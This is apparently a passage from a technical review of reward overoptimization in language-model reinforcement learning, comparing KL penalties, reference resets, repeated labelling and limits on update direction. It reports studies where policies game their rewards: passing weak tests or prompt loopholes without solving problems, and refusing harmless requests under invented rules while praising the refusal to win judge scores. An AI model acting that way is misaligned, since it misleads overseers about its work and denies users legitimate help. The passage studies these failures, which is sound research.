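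The theory behind the method is less secure than these results. It assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, while a language model chooses among discrete tokens. It also covers only sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the answer causes a large change in the score. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy could also have high scores across broad, flat regions of wrong answers, and that gradient regularization might then lead the policy into them.

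### Penalties that did not stop exploitation

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, got a much less favourable result for the KL penalty. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as a gold-standard judge that scores answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, then used those models as the judges in reinforcement learning. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately.

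Without a KL penalty, every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited that judge. Most got close to the maximum score from their own judge while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent the fall.

Liu and colleagues then added a KL penalty when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this largest judge, using coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy exploited the judge at every coefficient, in much the same way as without a penalty. They note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding.

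Clipping did not prevent the exploitation either. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with batches of 1,024 split into minibatches of 256. This gives four gradient steps per pass, so clipping could take effect from the second step. The runs without a penalty therefore had a limit on each update, and the penalized runs also had a limit on total drift. Their sweep does not include the divergence that each policy reached, so it is unclear whether the stronger penalties failed to keep the policy close to the initial one or whether the judge was already exploitable by policies close to it.

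The experiments also show that policies can exploit gold-standard judges. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b by refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them and praising their own refusal. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1. A rising gold score is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than a falling one is of decline. The gold score fell in the penalty sweep, which covered only a non-reasoning judge, so this problem does not undermine the finding that the policy exploited the judge it was trained with.

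### A limit built from the reward model's own data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, replaced distance from the initial policy with a direct estimate of which answers the reward model's training data covers. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), keeps the reward model's ability to predict text and trains the model to predict the answers in its preference data. The model then gives a probability for every possible next token at each point in an answer. A token counts as supported if its probability is above zero, and an answer is unsupported if any of its tokens is unsupported.

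To test this definition, they paired answers that policies produced during training with the initial policy's answers to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of pairs when the new answers were supported, about as often as on its ordinary test data. When the new answers were unsupported, agreement dropped to 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

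BSPO uses the definition to change PPO's value estimates, which predict the total reward that will follow from the text so far. It gives any unsupported token the lowest possible value, so training makes such tokens less likely. As long as the policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary training. By contrast, a KL penalty also penalizes the policy for moving towards answers that appear often in the reward model's training data but that the initial policy seldom gives.

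Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and used proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A gold model based on Llama3-8B labeled the 30,000 training pairs. The researchers compared BSPO with five other methods, including PPO with and without a KL penalty. The proxy score rose under every method, but most of the other five led to overoptimization. BSPO reached the highest gold scores, and its gold score kept rising throughout training.

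The BSPO paper also reports PPO runs with several KL coefficients and plots the gold score against the divergence from the initial policy. With the KL penalty, the gold score rose reliably only while the policy stayed close to the initial one, whereas BSPO avoided overoptimization at larger distances. Gao and colleagues had found that, for PPO with different KL penalties, the gold score depended only on the distance. This relationship did not hold for BSPO because it uses information about the reward model's data that a KL penalty does not use.

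BSPO comes closer than a KL penalty to a limit based on the validated region, but it does not correct the proxy's errors on supported pairs, and the proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of them. A whole answer can also be extremely unusual even if each of its tokens is supported. For example, 100 tokens that each have a probability of 1% would pass the test, although the whole answer has a probability of $10^{-200}$. Dai and colleagues add that some prompts may be unfamiliar to the reward model, in which case there may be no supported answer.

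### What could explain the disagreement

The experiments differ in their step limits, in the answers their proxies learned from and in how they measured success:

| Experiment | Step limit | Answers that the proxy learned from | Result with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | PPO, in all runs | The initial policy's | No better gold score at a given divergence |
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K with a judge | None | None for this task | Large gain for one policy, unclear for the other |
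| Ackermann and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | None | The initial policy's | Win rates 4 to 9 points higher |
| Liu and colleagues | Clipping, in all runs | Other models' | Exploitation at every coefficient |
| Dai and colleagues | PPO, in all runs | Many models' | Overoptimization at shorter distances than with BSPO |

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured success differently. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same divergence, whereas the GSM8K experiment compared them at the end of training. A penalty that only slows the policy's drift would make no difference in the first comparison but could make a large one in the second. Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps and checked whether exploitation appeared at all, which is a harder test for a method that may only delay it. The AlpacaFarm result is more difficult to reconcile with the others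 because every run stopped early.

The lack of a step limit may partly explain that result. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty was the only direct restriction on the policy's probabilities, so it may have stabilized training as clipping did in the other studies. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with clipping and several gradient steps per batch, then comparing the penalty's benefit with the original. Clipping alone is not enough, since policies trained with it still overoptimized in experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

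The coefficients are also hard to compare. The GRPO formula that Liu and colleagues give subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is therefore equivalent to 0.2 points per nat when the standard deviation is 2 points, but only 0.02 points per nat when it is 0.2 points. Once a policy gets nearly the maximum score every time, its scores lie close together, and the penalty becomes very weak relative to the score. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division, so their penalty did not weaken in this way. This could explain why a coefficient of 0.05 helped on GSM8K and failed with Liu and colleagues' judge.

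Another possible explanation is where the proxy's training answers came from. A KL penalty should help most if the reward model learned from the initial policy's answers, as it did on AlpacaFarm, where the penalty helped. Liu and colleagues deliberately trained their judges on answers from a pool of other models, and Dai and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from many models. In both cases, staying near the initial policy did not necessarily keep the trained policy near the proxy's training data.

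Two results do not fit this pattern. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the policy's own answers, yet the penalty did no better than early stopping. The GSM8K judge was a general-purpose model that had not been trained on any policy's answers to these problems, yet the penalty still prevented the larger policy's collapse.

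## Moving the reference policy and refreshing the reward

The KL penalties in those experiments compared the policy with a fixed initial policy, so they penalized total drift. Developers can also move the reference policy during training. If they replaced it after every update, the penalty would limit the size of each update instead. Several schemes fall between these two. Moving the reference does not change which outputs people have checked, unless people also label new outputs and retrain the reward model.

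### Replacing the reference at intervals

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rule-based rewards without first imitating example answers, with a moving reference. The developers used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 gradient steps. They took 16 gradient steps on each batch, so each reference lasted 25 batches. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or 26 reference periods. If every period had reached its optimum, the result would, by the composition rule, be equivalent to training with a single KL penalty toward the initial policy, with a coefficient of about 0.00004. This is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales the rewards and the periods may have ended well short of their optima.

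The step limit was loose too, at least for the later model, DeepSeek-R1. Its first stage of reinforcement learning used a clipping range of 10. A ratio could therefore reach 11 before a token with a positive advantage lost its gradient, and the lower limit of −9 had no effect because ratios are never negative.

DeepSeek-R1's developers relied on their choice of rewards instead. They used no reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. The second stage used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on preference rewards risked reward hacking. This limit suggests that the developers did not expect the KL penalty to keep the policy from exploiting a learned reward for long.

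ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, also resets its reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, explains why. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty can come to dominate the objective and slow learning. A reset returns the penalty to zero, so the reward can move the policy again.

*Scaling Up RL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, and reset the reference policy when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. Towards the end of the first run, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, training with the same settings improved the held-out scores again. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, including its momentum, and no experiment in the paper changes only the reference, so the recovery may have come from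 either change.

Within a period, the penalty works as before, but it measures distance from the latest reference instead of the initial policy. The best policy for that period lies within $\Delta R/\beta$ nats of the reference, where $\Delta R$ is the gain in proxy reward since the reset, but the total distance from the initial policy has no such limit. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a fixed reference and a coefficient of 1 keep the policy 0.5 nats from the initial policy. If developers reset the reference each time the policy settles, the policy is 50 nats from the initial policy after ten periods, even though it moves at most 0.5 nats from the reference in each period.

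### Resets without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on labelled pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that, for an exponential tilt, the reward of an answer equals $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so DPO can put the log-ratios directly into the Bradley–Terry model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimizes

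$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), which replaces the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the aim was to prevent a known fault in DPO, which often makes the preferred answer less likely along with the rejected one.

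The labels stay the same when the reference moves. Suppose annotators choose one answer over another 73% of the time. A perfect fit makes the expression in brackets equal to 1, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of the preferred answer against the other grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A reset returns both log-ratios to zero, and fitting the same labels again multiplies the odds by another 22,000. TR-DPO therefore limits how far fitting the labels can shift these odds between resets, but the total shift can grow without limit over repeated resets, even though the annotators' preference is still 73%.

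### Averages of past weights

Elastic Reset (Noukhovitch et al., 2023) moves the policy back toward the initial policy instead of moving the reference forward. During training, it keeps a running average of the policy's weights, starting from the initial weights. At each reset, the average becomes the new policy, and a new average starts from the initial weights.

This can limit total drift, because every average includes some of the initial weights. Let $w$ be the initial weights' share of the average at each reset, and $m$ the furthest that training moves the weights within a period. By the triangle inequality, if a policy starts one period at distance $x$ from the initial weights, it starts the next at a distance of at most $(1-w)(x+m)$. The distance therefore never exceeds $m/w$, however many periods there are. If the initial weights make up half of each average, the policy stays within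 $2m$ of them. This limits only the change in weights, and a small change in weights can change a policy's outputs considerably.

WARP, by Ramé and colleagues (2024), also averages weights, but from a starting point that moves. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe its interpolation step, which sets the starting weights for the next round to

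$$\theta_{k+1}^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_k^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_k^{\text{trained}}$$

In this version, the new starting point also becomes the reference for the KL penalty. With $\eta = 0.5$, half of each round's movement remains, so ten equal rounds in the same direction move the starting point five times as far as one round of training moves the policy. Interpolation slows the drift from the initial policy but does not limit it, because each interpolation moves the policy back only toward the start of the latest round.

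### What resets did to the true reward

Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold scores. They used models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen 2.5, and usually replaced the reference every 200 gradient steps. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary:

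| Model | Before preference training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

With GRPO, resets added 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the models and nothing for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. With DPO, they changed the win rate by less than 2 points in either direction.

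The gains did not carry over to AlpacaFarm. Compared with a fixed reference, resets raised the win rate by 0.5 points for the smallest model and lowered it by 0.5 points for the middle one and 3.6 for the largest. In two repetitions of the whole process with the middle model, resets did 3 to 4 points worse than the fixed reference once and 3 to 4 points better once. The better result came from the repetition with the most accurate reward model. Early stopping also made this a weak test of resets, because the smallest and largest models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval.

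Ackermann and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to test whether resets help on summarization only because they weaken the penalty on total distance from the initial policy. None of the fixed coefficients they tried gave as high a gold score at a given distance from that policy as resets did. In the comparison described earlier, the run with a coefficient of 0.3 and resets had a considerably higher gold score than the run with 0.06 and no resets, at a similar proxy reward.

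In the third test, they kept the initial policy as the reference and lowered the coefficient to $\beta/k$ in period $k$. This did better than a constant coefficient but worse than resets.

The last result is particularly informative. If the previous periods reached their optima exactly, $\pi_{k-1}$ is the initial policy tilted by $e^{(k-1)R/\beta}$. Substituting this into the objective for period $k$ gives

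$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{k-1}) = k\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \frac{\beta}{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0)\Big) + \text{constant}$$

The expression in brackets is the objective with the declining coefficient. The two methods would therefore have the same optimum in each period and the same gradient direction at every policy. Only the size of the gradient would differ, and Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, largely compensates for that. The benefit of resets must therefore come from something this ideal case leaves out.

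### Why the path could matter

It doesn't account for real periods ending somewhere other than the exact optimum. The new reference is then the policy that training found, including changes that no exponential tilt would make. Ackermann and colleagues argue that these changes can be useful, and that a reset, unlike a declining penalty on distance from the initial policy, keeps the next period near a good region that the previous one found.

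They explain what makes a region good with the idea behind gradient regularization, that a reward model is more accurate where small changes in the policy's parameters have little effect on the proxy reward. They followed a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model through several resets and measured sharpness as the largest fall in proxy reward across 32 random changes to its parameters. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell, and so did the sharpness and the reward model's prediction error on the policy's current summaries. The next period then started from a policy whose outputs the reward model ranked more accurately.

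This implies that developers should continue training for a while after the reward stops rising, whereas ProRL resets the reference when the reward stagnates. Longer periods between resets gave higher gold scores at a given distance from the initial policy. But in runs of 1,500 steps, longer periods also mean fewer resets, which makes the penalty on total distance stricter.

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly a correlation within training runs. Gradient norm, sharpness and prediction error fell together, which does not establish that the lower gradient norm reduced the error. Penalizing the gradient directly gave better results, which supports the explanation. However, the supporting theory covers continuous actions, not text, and the reward can still be wrong in a flat region.

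There is also a more mundane possibility. The composition rule assumes that training follows the gradient of the intended KL penalty. With GRPO's usual estimate and one gradient step per batch, it instead follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \parallel \pi)$. The best policy is then no longer an exponential tilt but

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c - R(y)}$$

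where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Successive solutions of this kind do not combine into one with a smaller coefficient. In the example with a short and a long answer, a coefficient of 0.06 without resets leaves the short answer with a probability of 2.9%. Five periods at 0.3 reduce it to 0.04%. Ackermann and colleagues took one gradient step per batch and used the standard estimate from a training library. If it was GRPO's usual one, the two runs that they expected to match did not have the same optimum in the first place. Repeating the comparison with the corrected penalty would show how much of the benefit depends on this.

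In practice, the equivalence between resets and a weaker penalty predicts the true reward poorly, because two runs with similar proxy rewards can differ in how much of that reward comes from errors in the proxy.

### When the checked outputs follow the policy

All these schemes move the reference but keep the same reward model. After ten resets, the penalty compares the policy with a recent version whose outputs may never have been checked. If people label the latest policy's outputs and retrain the reward model before continuing, the range of outputs on which the reward model has been validated moves with the policy. What matters then is how far the policy has moved since the last labelling round.

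In the earlier example, an answer's probability rose from 1% to 50%, and Tang and colleagues' coverage coefficient was about 5. Suppose the probability instead rises over four rounds, from 1% to 3%, 9%, 24% and finally 50%, and annotators label answers from the latest policy before each round. The coefficient then never exceeds 1.17. If each new reward model has a typical error of 0.1 on its own training answers, the average error stays below 0.12. Without the new labels, the coefficient would still reach about 5 by the end of the fourth round, which allows an average error of up to 0.5.

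Gao and colleagues used their formula for the gold score to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. A single round that moves the policy a distance $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy, gives a gold score of $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. If $k$ rounds each cover $d/k$, and people label new outputs before each one, the gains add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

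so the extra gain is $\beta d \log k$. With the earlier illustrative values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a single round of 20 nats gives a gold score of 1.8. Here $d$ is 4.47, so four rounds add 0.4 × 4.47 × ln 4 = 2.5, for a total of 4.3. Each round moves the policy only 1.25 nats from the one before. The peak also moves, from 20 nats to 321, and becomes four times as high.

The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. This requires each new reward model to be as robust as the first, although later policies may be harder to judge. The calculation also assumes that the distances $d/k$ add up, which happens when all rounds push the policy in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, four rounds of 1.25 nats would take the policy only 5 nats from the initial one.

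The gain also cannot keep growing as rounds are added. For the same 20 nats, a thousand rounds would add 12.4 according to the formula, but each round would be so short that the formula no longer applies. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum distance, which they did not determine. They also point out that repeated rounds do not reduce the errors captured by $\alpha$, such as those from independent noise in the proxy.

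### Tests of repeated rounds

Repeated labelling was in use before anyone had studied it closely. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used it in 2022, restarting each round from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. According to Wolf and colleagues, the purpose was to correct reward models that were unreliable at high scores, where they had little training data.

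Wolf and colleagues tested these choices over four rounds. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most of their proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy on the labels, then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

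New labels substantially narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores from round to round when each round restarted from the initial policy and the reward model was trained on all the labels collected so far. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score of first-round policies fell below zero, while that of fourth-round policies stayed above it. Keeping all the labels worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

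The researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the mismatch grew again once the policy had moved well beyond the answers that the reward model had learned from, and it grew fastest in the first round. One would expect this pattern if new labels extend the validated region by a limited distance.

Restarting from the initial policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same method of combining labels, restarted policies improved in every round. Starting from an interpolated policy, as in WARP, gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. Interpolation worked better with a reward model of 160 million parameters.

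Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of continued training partly to the policy's loss of variety. A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time explores little, and pairs of its answers are probably also of little use for training a new reward model. Restarting discards the flaws the policy has learned but keeps the labels that revealed them, so the next policy is trained with a reward model that has already been fitted to outputs from earlier policies. But each round repeats the optimization from the beginning, which may limit how far the policy can improve.

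These results are compatible with the case for limiting each round, because the limits were extremely weak. At the KL coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty for moving 100 nats was only 0.01 of reward, and the policies moved far from the labelled answers before anyone labelled new ones. Gao and colleagues' formula does not predict a recovery in that case. It makes the total gain $k$ times the gain from one round, so if each round lowers the gold score, further rounds lower it more. A fairer test would stop each round while the gold score was still rising, collect new labels, and then compare continuing from the current policy with restarting from the initial one.

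## Why reasoning and agent training dropped the total-distance penalty

New labels help a reward model stay accurate as the policy changes, but they are expensive. For mathematics, programming and work in a computer terminal, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the result. Since 2025, many of them have removed the total-distance penalty from this kind of training, while keeping some limit on each update.

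### Which published recipes have no penalty

*DAPO* left out the total-distance penalty in March 2025, and so did *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long answers. The team behind GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, started from a version of IcePop with a KL term and removed that term. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, has no reference policy. TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a terminal, has a KL coefficient of zero.

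Other recipes kept a weak penalty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a coefficient of 0.001 and *Scaling Up RL* used 0.0001, and both replaced the reference policy during training.

You can't tell from an algorithm's name whether a training recipe includes the total-distance penalty. The usual GRPO objective, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for DeepSeek-R1, includes a KL term, but developers can set its coefficient to zero. Secondary accounts also contain mistakes, such as the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which prints DAPO's objective with a KL term that DAPO's developers explicitly excluded. Even when a recipe does have a KL term, it may not limit total drift. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains an agent to navigate code repositories, penalizes divergence from the previous policy rather than the initial one, so its KL term limits each update.

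The same confusion probably explains why sources disagree about Kimi, Moonshot AI's series of models. Lambert, citing Moonshot's report on Kimi K3, states that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* describes an earlier Kimi recipe with a "K2" KL penalty, but this "K2" is a formula for estimating KL divergence (half the squared log-ratio), not the Kimi K2 model.

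*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses "Kimi-style" training, which defines a new objective at each iteration from the current policy $\pi_k$. With $b$ as a baseline subtracted from the reward, an objective of this type minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\left[\left(R(y) - b - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}\right)^2\right]$$

Expanding the square, dropping the part that does not depend on $\pi$ and dividing by $2\lambda$ gives

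$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\left[-(R(y)-b)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}\right)^2\right]$$

The second term is $\lambda$ times the K2 estimate. It keeps the policy near $\pi_k$, which changes at the next iteration, so it does not keep the policy near the initial one. If the baseline $b$ equals $\lambda \ln Z$, the minimum is the exponential tilt of $\pi_k$, and the composition rule applies. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* shows that with other baselines, the objective is generally biased away from that tilt.

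These recipes come from developers who publish their methods, so they can't show whether closed laboratories have dropped the penalty too. *DAPO* says that OpenAI's blog post on its reasoning model o1 conceals key training details, and says the same of DeepSeek's report on R1.

### The reasons developers give

Developers give quite different reasons for leaving the penalty out:

| Recipe | Reason for having no penalty | Limits on each update |
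|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Long reasoning takes the policy far from the initial one | Clipping, with ratios from 0.8 to 1.28 |
| GLM-5 | Faster improvement | The same clipping range, and IcePop with an interval of 0.5 to 2 |
| Aryabhata 2 | Too little memory for a second model | Clipping with a separate upper limit |
| TMax | Higher reward | DPPO with a threshold of 0.1 |

*DAPO* argues that the penalty suits training from human preferences, where the aim is to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to change much more, and its long answers make the penalty large. Suppose an answer has 10,000 tokens and the policy diverges from the initial one by an average of 0.01 nats per token. The whole-output divergence is then 100 nats. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 10, which is five times the difference in reward between a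 right and a wrong answer under DAPO's rule. Lowering the coefficient to 0.001 reduces the penalty to 0.1.

This is a good argument against the coefficients that developers used with reward models, but a much weaker one against DeepSeek-R1-Zero's coefficient. It also doesn't show whether the reward can still be trusted when the policy is that far from the initial one. DAPO's developers relied on a rule-based reward for that, and rewrote about 17,000 mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer, which a program can read with few errors.

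DAPO's experiments don't show how much removing the KL penalty affected accuracy, because none of the comparisons isolated it. The developers started from ordinary GRPO and added five changes one after another, and accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 30% to 50%. The changes concerned clipping, overlong answers, token weighting and prompt selection.

*GLM-5* also gives no comparison to support its claim that removing the penalty speeds up improvement. The closest controlled evidence comes from an experiment by Ackermann and colleagues on school maths problems. Under a rule-based reward, a KL penalty hurt the smaller policy but hardly affected the larger one.

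Aryabhata 2's developers dropped the total-distance penalty because the two H100 graphics processors they trained on could not hold both the policy and a reference policy in memory. This memory limit is unrelated to how reliable the reward is, and a larger computing budget would remove it.

Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. He also thinks that with agents, distance from the sampling policy now makes training runs fail, and distance from the initial policy matters less. An agent may take more than 20 turns, issuing commands and reading the results, while the training program keeps updating the weights. This makes samples stale, which adds to the mismatch between the inference and training engines.

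### The penalty in TMax

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this view in *TMAX*. They generated about 14,600 terminal tasks, each with a program to test the result, and trained Qwen models of several sizes. They mostly analyzed a model with 9 billion parameters, which could write up to 65,536 tokens and call tools up to 64 times per task. In each training batch, they compared 32 attempts at each of 8 tasks.

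Training often collapsed after about 300 steps. Instability increased once the agent had taken more than 10 turns, and it did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than 5. Ivison and colleagues reduced the problem by using DPPO, sampling larger groups of attempts, and computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, which brought the two engines' outputs closer together.

They also tried a small KL penalty. It made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward overall, so they left it out of the final recipe. They report neither the coefficient nor the size of either effect.

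The result concerns stability, and the reward is the training reward. A penalty that stops a policy from exploiting weak tests would also lower that reward, because exploited tests count as successes. Checking whether this happened would require comparing the penalized and unpenalized policies on tasks with better tests, and Ivison and colleagues report no such comparison.

Much of what the unpenalized model learned was useful. Its score rose from 16.1% to 28.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of terminal tasks; from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair; and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics. Exploiting flaws in the training tests would probably not have produced gains on all three. But we can't tell from these scores whether a penalized policy would have done better or worse.

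### How reliable the checkers are

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the checker accepts only correct results, however unusual the path to them. In a later version of their paper, Ivison and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to look for faults in their original 14,601 tasks:

| Main fault found | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The test accepts incomplete work | 11,160 | 76.4% |
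| The agent can find the answer or the tests in its environment | 1,592 | 10.9% |
| The instructions conflict with the test | 441 | 3.0% |
| Other faults | 283 | 1.9% |
| None | 1,125 | 7.7% |

The numbers depend on one model's judgement, and a weak test is not always easy to exploit. Still, few of these tests come close to being correct in every case. The researchers had the same model repair 12,440 of the tasks and removed another 1,036.

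GLM-5's developers also trained without the penalty when rewards did not come from simple rules. *GLM-5* reports that the reasoning stage, which covered mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, used pass-or-fail verdicts from "domain and source-specific judge models or evaluation systems". A judge model can have blind spots, as any learned reward can. The later general training stage combined rules, reward models and judge models, and the developers warn that the reward models are the easiest of the three to exploit.

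Whether a penalty helps against a faulty checker depends on what else can earn the reward. If a correct answer and an exploit both pass, the exponential tilt preserves their initial proportions. If the policy can't solve the problem, only the exploit passes. Suppose the initial policy finds the exploit once in a million answers, and passing earns 1 point. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward then exploits the checker 2.2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$, and practically always at $\beta = 0.001$. The penalty works only above a fairly sharp threshold, about 0.07 in this example, and few recipes for reasoning models have used coefficients that high.

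Unsolved problems are common in this kind of training. Ivison and colleagues estimate that their 9-billion-parameter model found a passing solution for roughly 60% of sampled tasks. The other tasks contribute no gradient until an attempt passes, and a weak test makes it more likely that the first passing attempt is a shortcut. GRPO then reinforces that attempt strongly because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When one answer in a group of 32 passes, its advantage is 5.6, compared with 1 for each passing answer when half the group passes.

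### An exploited checker with the penalty in place

In a preliminary workshop paper, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example of a weak penalty failing. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 24,379 mathematics problems, using a KL coefficient of 0.001 in every run. A loophole in the prompt let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

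Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the problems and to zero after two.

This is unsurprising given the size of the penalty. Even if the initial policy used the loophole only once in a billion answers, a policy that always used it would be 20.7 nats away from the initial policy, and the penalty would be about 0.02 points. The loophole was worth far more, since the final proxy reward exceeded the best true reward by about 0.4. Canceling that advantage would have required a coefficient of about 0.02, or more if the initial policy used the loophole more often.

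Every run used the same penalty coefficient, so the experiment can't show whether exploitation would have started sooner without the penalty or whether a stronger penalty would have prevented it. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without a penalty, but that doesn't settle the question either, because their checker made scattered errors that training could remove on its own, unlike a loophole that works on every problem. Language models also learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems in *SimHack* and in Wu and Tang's experiments.

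Neither a checkable answer nor a small penalty is enough to prevent exploitation. None of these experiments shows what a strong penalty would do against a loophole that works on most problems, which is when developers would need it most.

### Limiting the direction of updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues propose limiting the direction of each update instead of its distance. Their proposal is based on how a model's weights have changed since the start of training. A singular value decomposition splits the change in each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, ordered by size. Each part responds to one pattern in the layer's input and moves the output in one direction.

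In a run without reward hacking, the largest part's output direction changed little between steps 20 and 80, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. In a run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity was below 0.1. This correlation between two runs does not establish that the change of direction caused the hacking.

Their method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and finds the $K$ largest output directions of the resulting change in each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, it replaces the gradient $G$ of that matrix with

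$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

The columns of $U$ are the $K$ trusted directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ weights each by its share of their total size. With two trusted directions of sizes 3 and 1, the method keeps 75% of the gradient's component along the first and 25% of its component along the second, and discards everything else.

They compared this with gradient regularization and with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the training objective. The table gives the true reward:

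| Method | Highest value | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
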